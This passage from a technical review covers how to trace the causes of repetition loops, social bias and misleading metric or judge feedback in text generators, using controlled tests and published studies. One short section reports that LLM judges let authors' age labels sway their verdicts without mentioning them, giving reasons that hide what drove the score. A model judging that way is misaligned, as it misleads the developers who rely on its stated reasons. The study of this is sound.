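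For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 tasks designed to provoke loops, including long division and logic puzzles. In reasoning mode, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped on 62% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%. Neither Gemini nor Claude looped on a set of ordinary competition problems. Both date from 2025, so newer models may do better. In the statement loops Duan and colleagues examined, the model repeated the same ideas in different words before it began repeating exact text, so rep-n would not detect the start of the problem.

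Outside reasoning, loops are most visible in long chats and in small or compressed models, according to *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). Loops also depend on the prompt. When *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gave models neither a topic nor the usual chat formatting, 6.8% of the outputs were degenerate, many with long repeated phrases.

### A diagnostic sequence

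A developer whose generator gets stuck repeating text should first rerun it unchanged to see how often this happens, then test possible causes, starting with the easiest to check. The table lists only results that rule out a possible cause.

| Test | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace greedy decoding with nucleus sampling | As many loops | Greedy decoding as the main cause |
| Have a stronger model continue from just before the loop, with the same decoding | No loop | The prompt and decoding as a sufficient cause |
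| Run the model as it was before fine-tuning | As many loops | Fine-tuning as the main cause |
| Retrain without the most repetitive examples, and separately without equally many random ones | No difference between the two | Those examples as a main cause |
| Switch off the suspected units, and separately equally many random ones | No difference between the two | Those units as necessary for the loops |

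The opposite results are harder to interpret. If sampling stops the loops, the training may still be at fault, because the model could still give repeats too much probability. If switching off a unit stops the loops, the unit may have sustained them without starting them. Switching it off before a loop starts would help show whether it also triggers loops.

A repetition penalty makes words less probable once the model has used them. It can suppress repeats whatever their cause, so a reduction in repetition doesn't reveal why the model was repeating itself. The penalty also suppresses useful repeats. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty made one model write "I cannot help with thus". On a programming task, 22 of that model's 30 answers ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken code.

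Several tests may each point to a cause. *DharmaOCR* (2026) concludes that repetition has no single root cause. If sampling stops the loops, and so does removing repetitive examples from the training data, the data probably made repeats likely and greedy decoding selected them. Changing the decoding is then the easier fix, unless the task needs the same output every time.

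## Finding the causes of social bias

Social bias, where a generator treats people differently because of their gender, nationality or a similar attribute, seldom shows in a single output, whereas a reader can find a wrong date or a repeated sentence in one text. For example, the English sentence "The doctor has arrived" doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, but an Italian translation has to use "il dottore" or "la dottoressa", and either is correct. A system that makes every doctor a man and every nurse a woman is biased, even though each translation may be correct on its own.

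*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) measures bias from many translations together. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos, 2026) uses the model's probabilities, and argues that the model should stay uncertain when the source is ambiguous. The two approaches can disagree because decoding can exaggerate a preference. If a model gives "il dottore" a probability of 60% and "la dottoressa" 40%, random sampling produces the masculine form about 60% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that decoding settings can drastically change the measured bias, so developers should test with the settings that users will get.

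### Changing one attribute and generating again

A counterfactual test changes one attribute of the input and keeps everything else the same. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), which tests language models on judicial work, pairs a court decision with a copy that differs only in a legally irrelevant attribute, such as gender or nationality. A change in the model's judgment is evidence of bias. Generated text can vary between runs even when the input is the same, so developers testing a text generator have to compare many outputs.

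Suppose a chatbot writes reference letters from 100 sets of notes about employees. It writes each letter twice, once for "James" and once for "Emily", with matching pronouns. The developer counts the letters for each name that call the employee a leader.

| | Emily's letter says "leader" | Emily's letter doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| James's letter says "leader" | 38 | 24 |
| James's letter doesn't | 6 | 32 |

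James is described as a leader in 62 letters and Emily in 44. The evidence comes from the 30 sets of notes where the two letters differ, of which 24 favor James and 6 favor Emily. If the names made no difference, these should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests. A single letter doesn't prove anything, since some of the differences favor Emily.

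Names can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so the developer should use several for each gender. Comparing James with other male names would show how much the counts vary when gender stays the same.

Changing the name also helps to separate the generator's bias from bias in its input. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found the two hard to tell apart in naturally occurring articles. If newspapers write more about the families of female politicians, a faithful summariser will too. When two versions of an article differ only in the name, a consistent difference between their summaries must come from the summariser.

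Averages can still hide a bias. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tested how translation systems choose a gender for first-person speakers. Even systems with balanced overall scores were biased, in different ways for different product categories. The developer of the letter writer should therefore also compare the counts within each profession.

### Wrong nationalities from names

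*When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus et al., 2023) uses name changes to study a bias that causes factual errors. The researchers replaced each person's name in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies with one from another country, but left the stated nationality unchanged. One article described the sprinter Antoine Richard as a former athlete from France. When the researchers renamed him Naoki Tsukahara, a summariser based on the language model BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother".

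A fact checker could mark "Tokyo" as unsupported, but it would look like any other invented detail. To find a pattern, the team sampled 400 altered articles for each pair of countries and counted the summaries that gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the stated one. They also gave the underlying language models, before any training on summaries, the unfinished sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked whether each model ranked the country matching the name first.

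| Origin of the new name | Wrong nationality, BART | Wrong nationality, PEGASUS | Country guessed from name, BART | Country guessed from name, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8% | 0.6% | 14.3% | 12.3% |
| Europe | 13.1% | 1.4% | 54.5% | 18.5% |
| Asia | 27.1% | 4.6% | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Africa | 3.7% | 1.6% | 35.3% | 15.7% |

PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copies longer passages from the article. Both models tended to make more errors for countries they could predict more easily from names, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

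The regional differences probably don't come from the models having memorised the Wikipedia pages of the people whose names the team inserted. All the names came from Wikipedia, so memorisation should have affected every region. The team also tried names from another source and found a similar pattern, with error rates of 2% for French names, 4% for German, 26% for Chinese and 32% for Vietnamese.

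The name changes show that the name triggers the wrong nationality, because nothing else in the article changed. The evidence that the association comes from pretraining is weaker, because it is a correlation across 15 countries. A direct test would be to weaken the association in the pretrained model, train that model on summaries as before, and repeat the name changes. Ladhak and colleagues do not establish why the association is strongest for Asian names, but they suggest stereotyped descriptions in the training text, languages spoken mainly in one country, and easily recognised spellings as possible reasons.

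Later training affected how often the error occurred. Training only a small set of added parameters, called adapters, cut BART's overall error rate from 12.9% to 6.7%, with a small loss in ROUGE. The order of nationalities stayed the same, with Asian names causing the most errors and European names the second most, and the paper concludes that the choice of training method leaves the distribution of errors across nationalities essentially unchanged. But the gap varied, with Asian names causing 2.1 times as many errors as European ones after ordinary training, 1.6 times as many with adapters, and 3.8 times as many when the team trained only the last layer.

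Other biases may have other causes. Steed, Panda and colleagues found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that, in two classification tasks, reducing bias in the pretrained model did little to reduce discrimination after fine-tuning. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better. A developer should therefore test both stages. Reducing the errors won't identify their cause either. *AdvSumm* (2025) lowered BART's error rates for Asian nationalities with adversarial training, which, like a repetition penalty, could work without addressing the original cause.

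### Bias in the metric

A biased metric can make an unbiased generator look biased or hide a real bias. Suppose a judge grades the reference letters out of 100. The developer has it grade each letter twice, once with the original name and pronouns and once with them swapped. These average scores are invented.

| | Judge sees "James" | Judge sees "Emily" |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written for James | 84 | 81 |
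| Letters written for Emily | 80 | 77 |

Of the 7-point gap between 84 and 77, 3 points come from the judge, because the same letter loses 3 points when the name changes to Emily. The other 4 come from what the chatbot wrote. An ordinary evaluation would report only the total gap. If the judge had scored letters 4 points higher with Emily's name, the two biases would have cancelled out and that evaluation would have found no gap. The 4 points from the chatbot's writing also depend on which kinds of writing the judge scores highly, so people should read some of the letters before concluding that the chatbot is biased.

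*Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023) found that biased metrics couldn't distinguish biased captions from debiased ones. Using such a metric as a training reward made the generator more biased.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested reference-based metrics with pairs of sentences. In one reference, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate has "she needed a desk" and the other "he needed a desk". Nothing indicates the clerk's gender, so both deserve the same score, but BERTScore gave 70 to "she" and 39 to "he". In a similar sentence about a satisfied chief, "he" got 63 and "she" 43. The paper defines a metric's bias as the average gap over N pairs:

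bias = (1/N) Σ |S₁ − S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two candidates, rescaled so that the metric's lowest score on the test set is 0 and its highest is 100. For gender, the five metrics built on language models had gaps of 7 to 21 points, while the word-overlap metrics stayed below 1.3. Word counting treats "he" and "she" alike here because neither is in the reference. The absolute value means that the formula measures sensitivity to gender rather than a preference for stereotypes. A metric that favoured the stereotype by 10 points in one pair and opposed it by 10 in the next would have a bias of 10. The paper's individual examples do all favour the stereotype.

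BLEURT had the highest average bias across six attributes, including race, religion and age. The researchers suspect that it learned bias from the human ratings used to train it. How a metric used its language model generally affected bias more than which model it used.

### Gender bias in translation metrics

WMT25 invited researchers to submit challenge sets, which are tests designed to expose weaknesses in metrics. Lavie and colleagues describe one called GAMBIT+, which starts from English, Turkish and Finnish texts that mention an occupation without revealing the worker's gender. Each text has a masculine and a feminine translation in each of 11 languages, and the two differ only in gender.

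Every metric gave significantly different scores to the two versions. With over 550,000 translations, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. After normalisation, the average gap was over 100% for UvA-MT and over 70% for rankedCOMET, but under 4% for several others. Most metrics favoured men overall, but they often favoured women in nursing, midwifery and cleaning. An average can hide these preferences, because a 5-point preference for male engineers and a 5-point preference for female nurses would cancel out.

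Equal scores aren't always a good sign, because a metric may simply fail to notice gender. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 reference-free metrics. A judge based on Mistral 7B gave masculine and feminine translations of ambiguous sentences almost the same average score. But when an earlier sentence revealed the person's gender, it still gave the right and wrong translations identical scores in 85% of cases. Zaranis and colleagues therefore also calculated

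Φ = error rate for women / error rate for men

where an error means failing to score the correct gender higher. The first two columns of results below are for metrics that received the earlier sentence in English, and the last two for metrics that also received its translation.

| Metric | Errors, English only | Φ, English only | Errors, with translation | Φ, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
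| CometKiwi 22 | 28% | 0.84 | 19% | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 14% | 2.20 | 14% | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XXL | 20% | 4.97 | 20% | 5.47 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 22% | 1.54 | 28% | 1.60 |

Translating the earlier sentence made CometKiwi 22 more accurate overall but far less fair. A developer who looked only at the total error rate would have chosen the less fair version.

These preferences can affect later generators. Developers often use metrics to discard poor training data. In an Italian test, a cut-off of 0.8 on CometKiwi 23 XXL kept 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the equally valid feminine ones. The effect on a translation model's output is less predictable. When Zaranis and colleagues used metrics to choose among 50 candidate translations, CometKiwi 22 slightly widened the gap between masculine and feminine forms, from 45.7 to 46.8. CometKiwi 23 XXL narrowed it to 43.5, although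 it had the stronger preference for masculine forms in the paired test. Developers should therefore measure bias in the output as well as in the metric.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, found that newer metrics also favour men, and used paired scores to correct them. For ambiguous sources, their system writes versions of a translation in other genders, has an ordinary metric score them all, and takes the difference b between the highest and lowest scores. A language-model judge then also scores the translation, with instructions to look for gender bias:

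final score = w · judge's score + (1 − w) · metric's score, with w = 5b / (1 + 5b)

If the versions score between 0.80 and 0.84, b is 0.04 and w is 0.17, so the judge has about a sixth of the influence. With CometKiwi 22 as the metric, the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores for French rose from 0.978 to 0.986, where 1 means equal scores. The remaining gap may partly come from bias in the judge, since the same language model had a ratio of 0.966 when given an ordinary error-marking prompt.

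### Whether attributions reveal the bias

Leiter and colleagues proposed that attributions could expose a biased metric by giving high importance to sensitive words, such as names. The closest demonstration for a metric is a single example in *BERTScore is Unfair*. MoverScore's word-matching table paired "she" in the output with "nurse" in the reference, but paired "he" with "the", which helps to explain why "she" scored higher. However, the scores had already revealed the bias, and the paper describes metrics such as BLEURT as too opaque to examine this way.

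An attribution for one text is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a metric gives 0.84 to "Il dottore è arrivato" and 0.80 to "La dottoressa è arrivata", and would give 0.50 to an empty translation. The Shapley values must add up to 0.34 for the first and 0.30 for the second. If "dottore" gets 0.14 and "dottoressa" gets 0.10, a reader who sees only the second explanation will think that "dottoressa" helped the score. The bias appears only when the two texts are compared. Their scores are enough to reveal it, but the attributions also show that the noun caused the gap, rather than the ending of "arrivata".

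High importance for a gendered word can also be correct. If the source calls the doctor "she", a good metric should react strongly to the masculine "dottore".

Research on classifiers gives some support to Leiter and colleagues' proposal. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that attributions identified biased predictions in hate-speech detection effectively, and better than a language-model judge did. But they weren't reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. *GECOBench* (2024) found that gender bias affects the attributions themselves, so developers can't tell whether a suspicious attribution comes from a biased model or from other artefacts of the data. Attributions may therefore help to select cases for paired tests, but nobody seems to have shown that they can replace those tests for metrics.

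### Biased reasons that a judge leaves out

Written reasons have a more basic problem. A judge may mark Emily's letter down because of her name but write only that it lacks detail. In the cue tests described earlier, Marioriyad and colleagues found that labels giving the author's age systematically influenced the judges' verdicts, but the judges almost never mentioned them. The judges never mentioned gender labels either, but there was no evidence that those labels systematically affected their verdicts. A developer therefore couldn't have told from the explanations which label mattered.

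Strong judges also need to be tested for bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong models were highly susceptible to several.

Comparing scores avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the judge's explanation. In the reference letter example, the judge takes off 3 points when the name is "Emily", whether or not its explanation mentions the name. But the comparison doesn't show how the name affects the score.

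The written reasons can help with that if the developer compares them across groups too. Suppose the judge calls 15 of 100 letters "boastful" when they are about Emily, but only 4 of the same letters when they are about James. Each complaint might sound fair alone, but together they suggest that the judge applies a different standard of modesty to women. To check, the developer could tell the judge to ignore boasting and score both versions again. If the gap stays at 3 points, something else is probably causing it. Hiding names and pronouns from the judge would be a simpler fix for letters, but it wouldn't work for Italian translations, where the grammar reveals the gender.

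## Whether explanations help people and systems correct faults

Celikyilmaz and colleagues expected explanations to help developers find the causes of a system's faults. A fair test compares people or programs that receive explanations with others that receive only a score or no feedback. It also has to distinguish correcting a text from finding the fault in the generator. Most studies measure corrections, and few include a group that sees only a score.

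### Debugging text classifiers

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviews 15 studies that used explanations to repair language-processing models. In each study, a program explained the model, someone commented on the explanation, and the researchers used the comments to change the model. Ten of the studies recruited people and four simulated them.

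In one of the 15, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) showed crowd workers LIME explanations for ten predictions about newsgroup messages and asked which words should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice more. The classifier generalised better after every round.

This comes close to finding a root cause, because misleading words in the training data were one reason the classifier failed on other texts. But the conditions were favourable, because the newsgroup collection is full of such words, which is partly why five of the 15 studies used it, and a word from a message header obviously has nothing to do with religion. Almost all the studies were about text classification, and none were about translation or summarisation.

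Less obvious faults were harder to repair. Lertvittayakumjorn and others built FIND, a tool that shows people word clouds for the features a classifier has learned and lets them switch features off. It worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on a sentiment classifier applied to reviews of a different type of product.

Simulated feedback can make debugging look easier than it is. In one study, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and supplied the true label whenever an explanation pointed to a suspicious example. That shows what perfect feedback would achieve, but real people tend to comment on the few features that surprise them most, and lay people are poor at correcting numerical weights. Corrections that improve individual predictions can also make the model worse overall.

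Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found evidence of over-reliance: more detailed explanations led some users to accept wrong predictions, and some people trusted explanations they didn't fully understand because the software was popular and its charts were attractive. In another experiment, showing people everything inside a model made them worse at noticing its flaws, probably because there was too much to read. But explanations of poor models have also lowered people's trust, as they should. This seems to happen when the explanation makes the flaw obvious.

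### Causes that nobody has pointed out

A developer who is looking for a root cause usually doesn't know what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested that situation with image classifiers. They planted shortcuts in the training data, for example by adding a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated

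spurious score = P(model predicts the shortcut's class once the tag is added)

using only images without the tag that the model had put in another class. If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 such images into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.90. They treated a model as faulty above 0.85 and as sound below 0.1.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew about possible shortcuts. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. The table shows the median answer, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely".

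| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the faulty models conclusively. Only the concept method led warned participants to do so. This method measures how far predictions depend on a concept the user names, such as a striped pattern, so it suits people who already have a suspicion.

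The median ratings are slightly more encouraging than this conclusion. Without explanations, unwarned participants rated the faulty and sound models equally. With highlighted pixels or concepts, they rated the faulty model one point lower. The explanations apparently made people hesitate, which could prompt a closer look, but developers would still have to find the fault.

Highlights could also raise false alarms. When the researchers put the tag on an image, the attribution methods often highlighted it even for models that ignored it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods struggled to reveal it even to someone who was looking for it.

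These results may not carry over to text, where a LIME explanation can directly show a misleading word. But a judge's preference for long answers is more like the blurred background, since no particular word is responsible for it. Adebayo and colleagues cite research on text classifiers in which the success of attributions depended on the task and the type of shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some explainers' ability to reveal unknown shortcuts. However, it evaluates the explainers rather than what people do with the explanations, which is the harder question.

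### Translators who see highlighted errors

For *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct the same machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, 413 passages in all. A quarter of the translators saw no highlights. The others saw one of three kinds:

- **Consensus:** words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
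- **xCOMET:** errors marked by the trained metric.
- **Uncertainty:** words about which the translation model itself was unsure.

The researchers first measured each translator's speed, then spread fast and slow translators evenly over the groups.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Their speed depended more on the individual translator and the text. Two thirds of the translators with highlights worked more slowly on the biomedical abstracts than they later did without highlights, some taking twice as long. The same proportion worked faster with highlights on social media posts, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a highlighted problem of style.

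Italian translators who saw highlights also edited more, changing 12 to 16% of the text, compared with 5% for those who saw none. To find out whether the highlights marked real problems or prompted unnecessary edits, the researchers compared them with the edits of translators who had not seen them. The table shows the share of highlighted text that translators changed.

| Highlights | Italian, shown | Italian, not shown | Dutch, shown | Dutch, not shown |
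|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 37% | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| xCOMET | 28% | 14% | 24% | 28% |
| Uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 20% | 22% |

Italian translators were about twice as likely to change a passage when it was highlighted, but Dutch translators were not. Each group had only three translators per language, so the difference may be due to the individual translators, although Sarti and colleagues suspect that culture plays a part.

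Some of the extra editing was useful. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and false negations, and translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of them. With three translators per group, each group had only 39 chances to correct one of these errors, so a few corrections could account for the difference. The groups were much closer in ratings of whole passages, because nearly all the translators had left little to improve.

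Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced them or helped them find errors they would have missed. The Italian edit counts suggest otherwise, so developers shouldn't rely on questionnaires to measure over-reliance. Translators also had a low opinion of the consensus highlights, even though these came from fellow translators, which makes it doubtful that more accurate highlighting would be enough. None of the highlights came with a reason, and Sarti and colleagues propose justifying them with suggested corrections.

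### Experts who read a metric's report

In a preliminary study, Popov and colleagues gave experts full error reports from the three-model version of ORBIT. One group marked errors in 600 English–Russian passages, read the reports, and then revised its marks. Another group had the reports from the start. The scores are out of 100.

| | Errors per passage | Major errors | Accuracy score | Fluency score |
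|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, before the report | 5.60 | 1.00 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| First group, after the report | 7.04 | 1.11 | 72.3 | 72.1 |
| Second group, report from the start | 6.00 | 1.03 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| ORBIT's report | 8.09 | 0.78 | 60.2 | 59.7 |

The experts evidently didn't just copy the reports they read. The first group moved 58% of the way to ORBIT's error count but only 26% of the way to its accuracy score, and it marked more major errors after reading reports that contained fewer of them.

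It is harder to say whether the reports made the experts more accurate. People tend to find more problems when they look at a text a second time, and no group took a second look without a report. The second group, which looked only once, marked barely more errors than the first group had at the start. The study also measured how much the experts changed their minds but did not check their new marks against an independent standard. A metric's builders should be careful about letting annotators read its reports while preparing test data, because the metric will then agree with that data better even if it hasn't improved.

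### Flags worth an analyst's time

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and uses judge models to check their output for faults. Each judge checks for one kind of fault, such as false claims or excessive praise, and returns a verdict with a written reason. An analyst reads the flagged cases and may recommend changing the product. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues describe how false alarms overwhelmed this process. They had a second model recheck about 140,000 failing verdicts from six months of use, and it disagreed with 94% of them. One vendor upgrade of the judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the products had not got worse.

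The team changed 21 judges in three ways. They chose a model for each judge separately, rewrote many of the rubrics to reserve failure for clear cases, and ran most of the judges several times, raising a flag only if every run failed the text. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a good answer 20% of the time and rightly fails a bad one 95% of the time. With three independent runs, the rates become

0.20³ = 0.8% and 0.95³ = 86%

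so false alarms almost vanish at the cost of some real faults. In practice the runs aren't independent, because they share a model and a rubric. A judge that misreads its rubric will do so every time, and only a better rubric will help.

In one case, the team found and corrected a root cause that was in the judge itself. Its rubric for excessive praise failed any answer with three or more phrases of praise close together, including warm comments that told a student exactly what was good and what to improve. The new version requires the praise to be unambiguously excessive and to dominate the answer.

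On 2,482 artificial test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number that people confirmed as real rose from 24 to 43, raising precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. All 21 judges also caught every deliberately severe failure written for them, although the smallest set had only 12 cases.

The improvement is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. The team tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them. It also audited the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the first set and reading every flag in the second, so the rise from 24 to 43 may partly reflect the difference in auditing. Of the 43 confirmed flags, 30 concerned cut-off or malformed answers, which are easier to recognise than a subtle bias.

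The one clear use of the written reasons was in the first audit, where rules discarded flags whose reasoning contradicted their verdict. Rohlfs and colleagues didn't test whether analysts worked faster or better with the reasons, or count how many product faults the flags helped to fix. Higher precision would save analysts time even if the judges gave no reasons.

### Rejecting a text for the right reason

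Netflix uses a generator to write short messages that recommend a title by comparing it with something the member has watched. If a judge rejects a message, the system adds the judge's reason to the generator's prompt and requests another draft. It drops the message after three failed retries. A correct rejection with a wrong reason is harmful here because it leads the generator to change something that wasn't at fault.

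Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, therefore check the reasons as well as the verdicts. Human raters explain why they reject a message, and a second model compares the judge's reason with theirs:

reasoning agreement = messages rejected by both for the same reason / messages rejected by people

Suppose people reject 100 messages, and the judge rejects 80 of them but gives the same reason as the people for only 60. An ordinary test would score the judge at 80%, but its reasoning agreement is 60%. The second model, which compares the reasons, agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time on 300 pairs.

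Kong and colleagues use the mismatches to improve the judge. Over several rounds, a language model is given the judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's rubric. One version of the method counts only wrong verdicts as mistakes, while the other also includes right verdicts with wrong reasons. The team compared the two versions on three criteria, with eight random splits of the data for each.

On the first criterion, adding the reasons helped the judge catch more bad messages but also made it reject more good ones. On the second, the original rubric was already nearly perfect, and the versions did equally well. On the third, rubrics written from verdicts alone got worse in every round, so the system kept essentially the original. Adding the reasons produced a better rubric. This is unusually direct evidence that reasons can add something to verdicts. One small weakness is that the version with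 reasons also showed the model more examples, which might have helped by themselves.

The evidence that the judge's reasons help the generator is weaker. With four generators and 1,000 messages, the share that passed rose with every retry. But some new drafts will pass by luck. If each draft had an independent 60% chance, then

1 − 0.4⁴ = 97%

of messages would pass within three retries, even if the generator ignored the reasons entirely. Kong and colleagues report no retries without a reason, which would have shown how much of the rise was luck. The weakest generator was still below 50% after 12 retries, so reasons clearly can't make up for a lack of ability.

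Netflix also ran a five-week experiment on tens of millions of members. Those who saw the messages watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with something to watch. The control group saw no messages, so the result supports showing judged messages but can't separate the effect of the judge, or of its reasons, from the effect of showing messages.

Netflix's weekly human checks of about 300 messages found faults that the agreement figures did not reflect. For example, two stand-up specials could share descriptive tags but come from very different cultural settings. When a fault like this recurs, Netflix's experts rewrite the guidelines for the raters and the judge.

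### Systems that revise their own text

*FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes more of the missing comparisons. The researchers had GPT-4o improve 3,000 answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether terminally ill people should have a right to euthanasia. Language models often answer these evasively. The researchers defined ten types of error in three categories: content (bias and disrespect for other opinions), logic (gaps and repetition), and appropriateness (failing to answer the question). The table shows how much each kind of help reduced the share of sentences with errors.

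| What GPT-4o received | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the answer | 10% | 9% | 21% |
| Definitions of the error types | 35% | 7% | 14% |
| Definitions and a list of explained errors | 38% | 12% | 24% |
| Definitions and a score with a justification for each category | 29% | 16% | 33% |

The first row matters most for judging the others, because just asking for a better answer achieved two thirds of the study's best-known result, a 33% reduction in appropriateness errors. For content, most of the benefit came from the definitions, and adding scores with justifications made the result worse. Feedback on the particular answer helped more with logic and appropriateness. A general justification may suit these better than a list of errors because an evasive answer is often flawed as a whole.

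No version received a score without a justification, so we can't tell how much the justifications helped beyond the scores. GPT-4o also wrote the feedback, made the revisions and graded them. This gave revisions based on its feedback an advantage in grading, whether or not readers would agree with that feedback. The researchers checked 53 pieces of feedback by hand and found about 80% acceptable.

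People preferred the revised answer to the original in 88% of 150 comparisons, but they did not compare it with the answer GPT-4o produced when simply asked to improve the original. When they preferred the original, it tended to be good already. A system that revises every answer will therefore make some good ones worse. Systems in the WMT25 correction task similarly struggled to keep their edits small.

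Written feedback can also improve the instructions a system works from, which should help with every later text. Netflix's method for rewriting rubrics does this. Kong and colleagues describe it as a simpler relative of GEPA, though Netflix didn't compare the two. GEPA has a language model reflect on a system's failures and propose new prompts, and it keeps a pool of prompts that are good at different things. Its developers say it can outperform reinforcement learning, which learns from numerical rewards. That result wouldn't show how much the written feedback helps, because GEPA rewrites a prompt while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A cleaner test would run the same prompt optimiser twice, once with written feedback and once with scores alone.

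### Who has measured finding a cause

Apart from the older classifier studies, only one of the six projects, by Adebayo and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people detect an unknown cause, and its models classified images. The work on translators, annotators and Korean answers measured changes to texts or error marks, and MagicSchool and Netflix measured how well their judges worked. None of the six measured whether seeing a metric's reasons made developers more likely to find out why a text generator had gone wrong.

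Such an experiment would be feasible because researchers already know how to introduce faults with known causes. They could prepare ten summarisers that all get dates wrong, some because their training examples were altered and others because the system cuts off the end of each article. All developers would receive the same summaries and tools for rerunning the systems. One group would see only scores, a second would see scores and marked errors, and a third would see written reasons as well. The researchers would record how many causes each group identified and how long it took.

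A few of the reasons should be deliberately wrong. If a report attributes an error to the training data when the real cause is that the input article was cut short, a developer who relies on the report too much will retrain the model without checking the input. Suppose the third group finds seven causes out of ten when the reasons are sound but only two when they are wrong, while developers with scores alone find five. Reasons would then help developers find more causes on average only if they were right more than 60% of the time.
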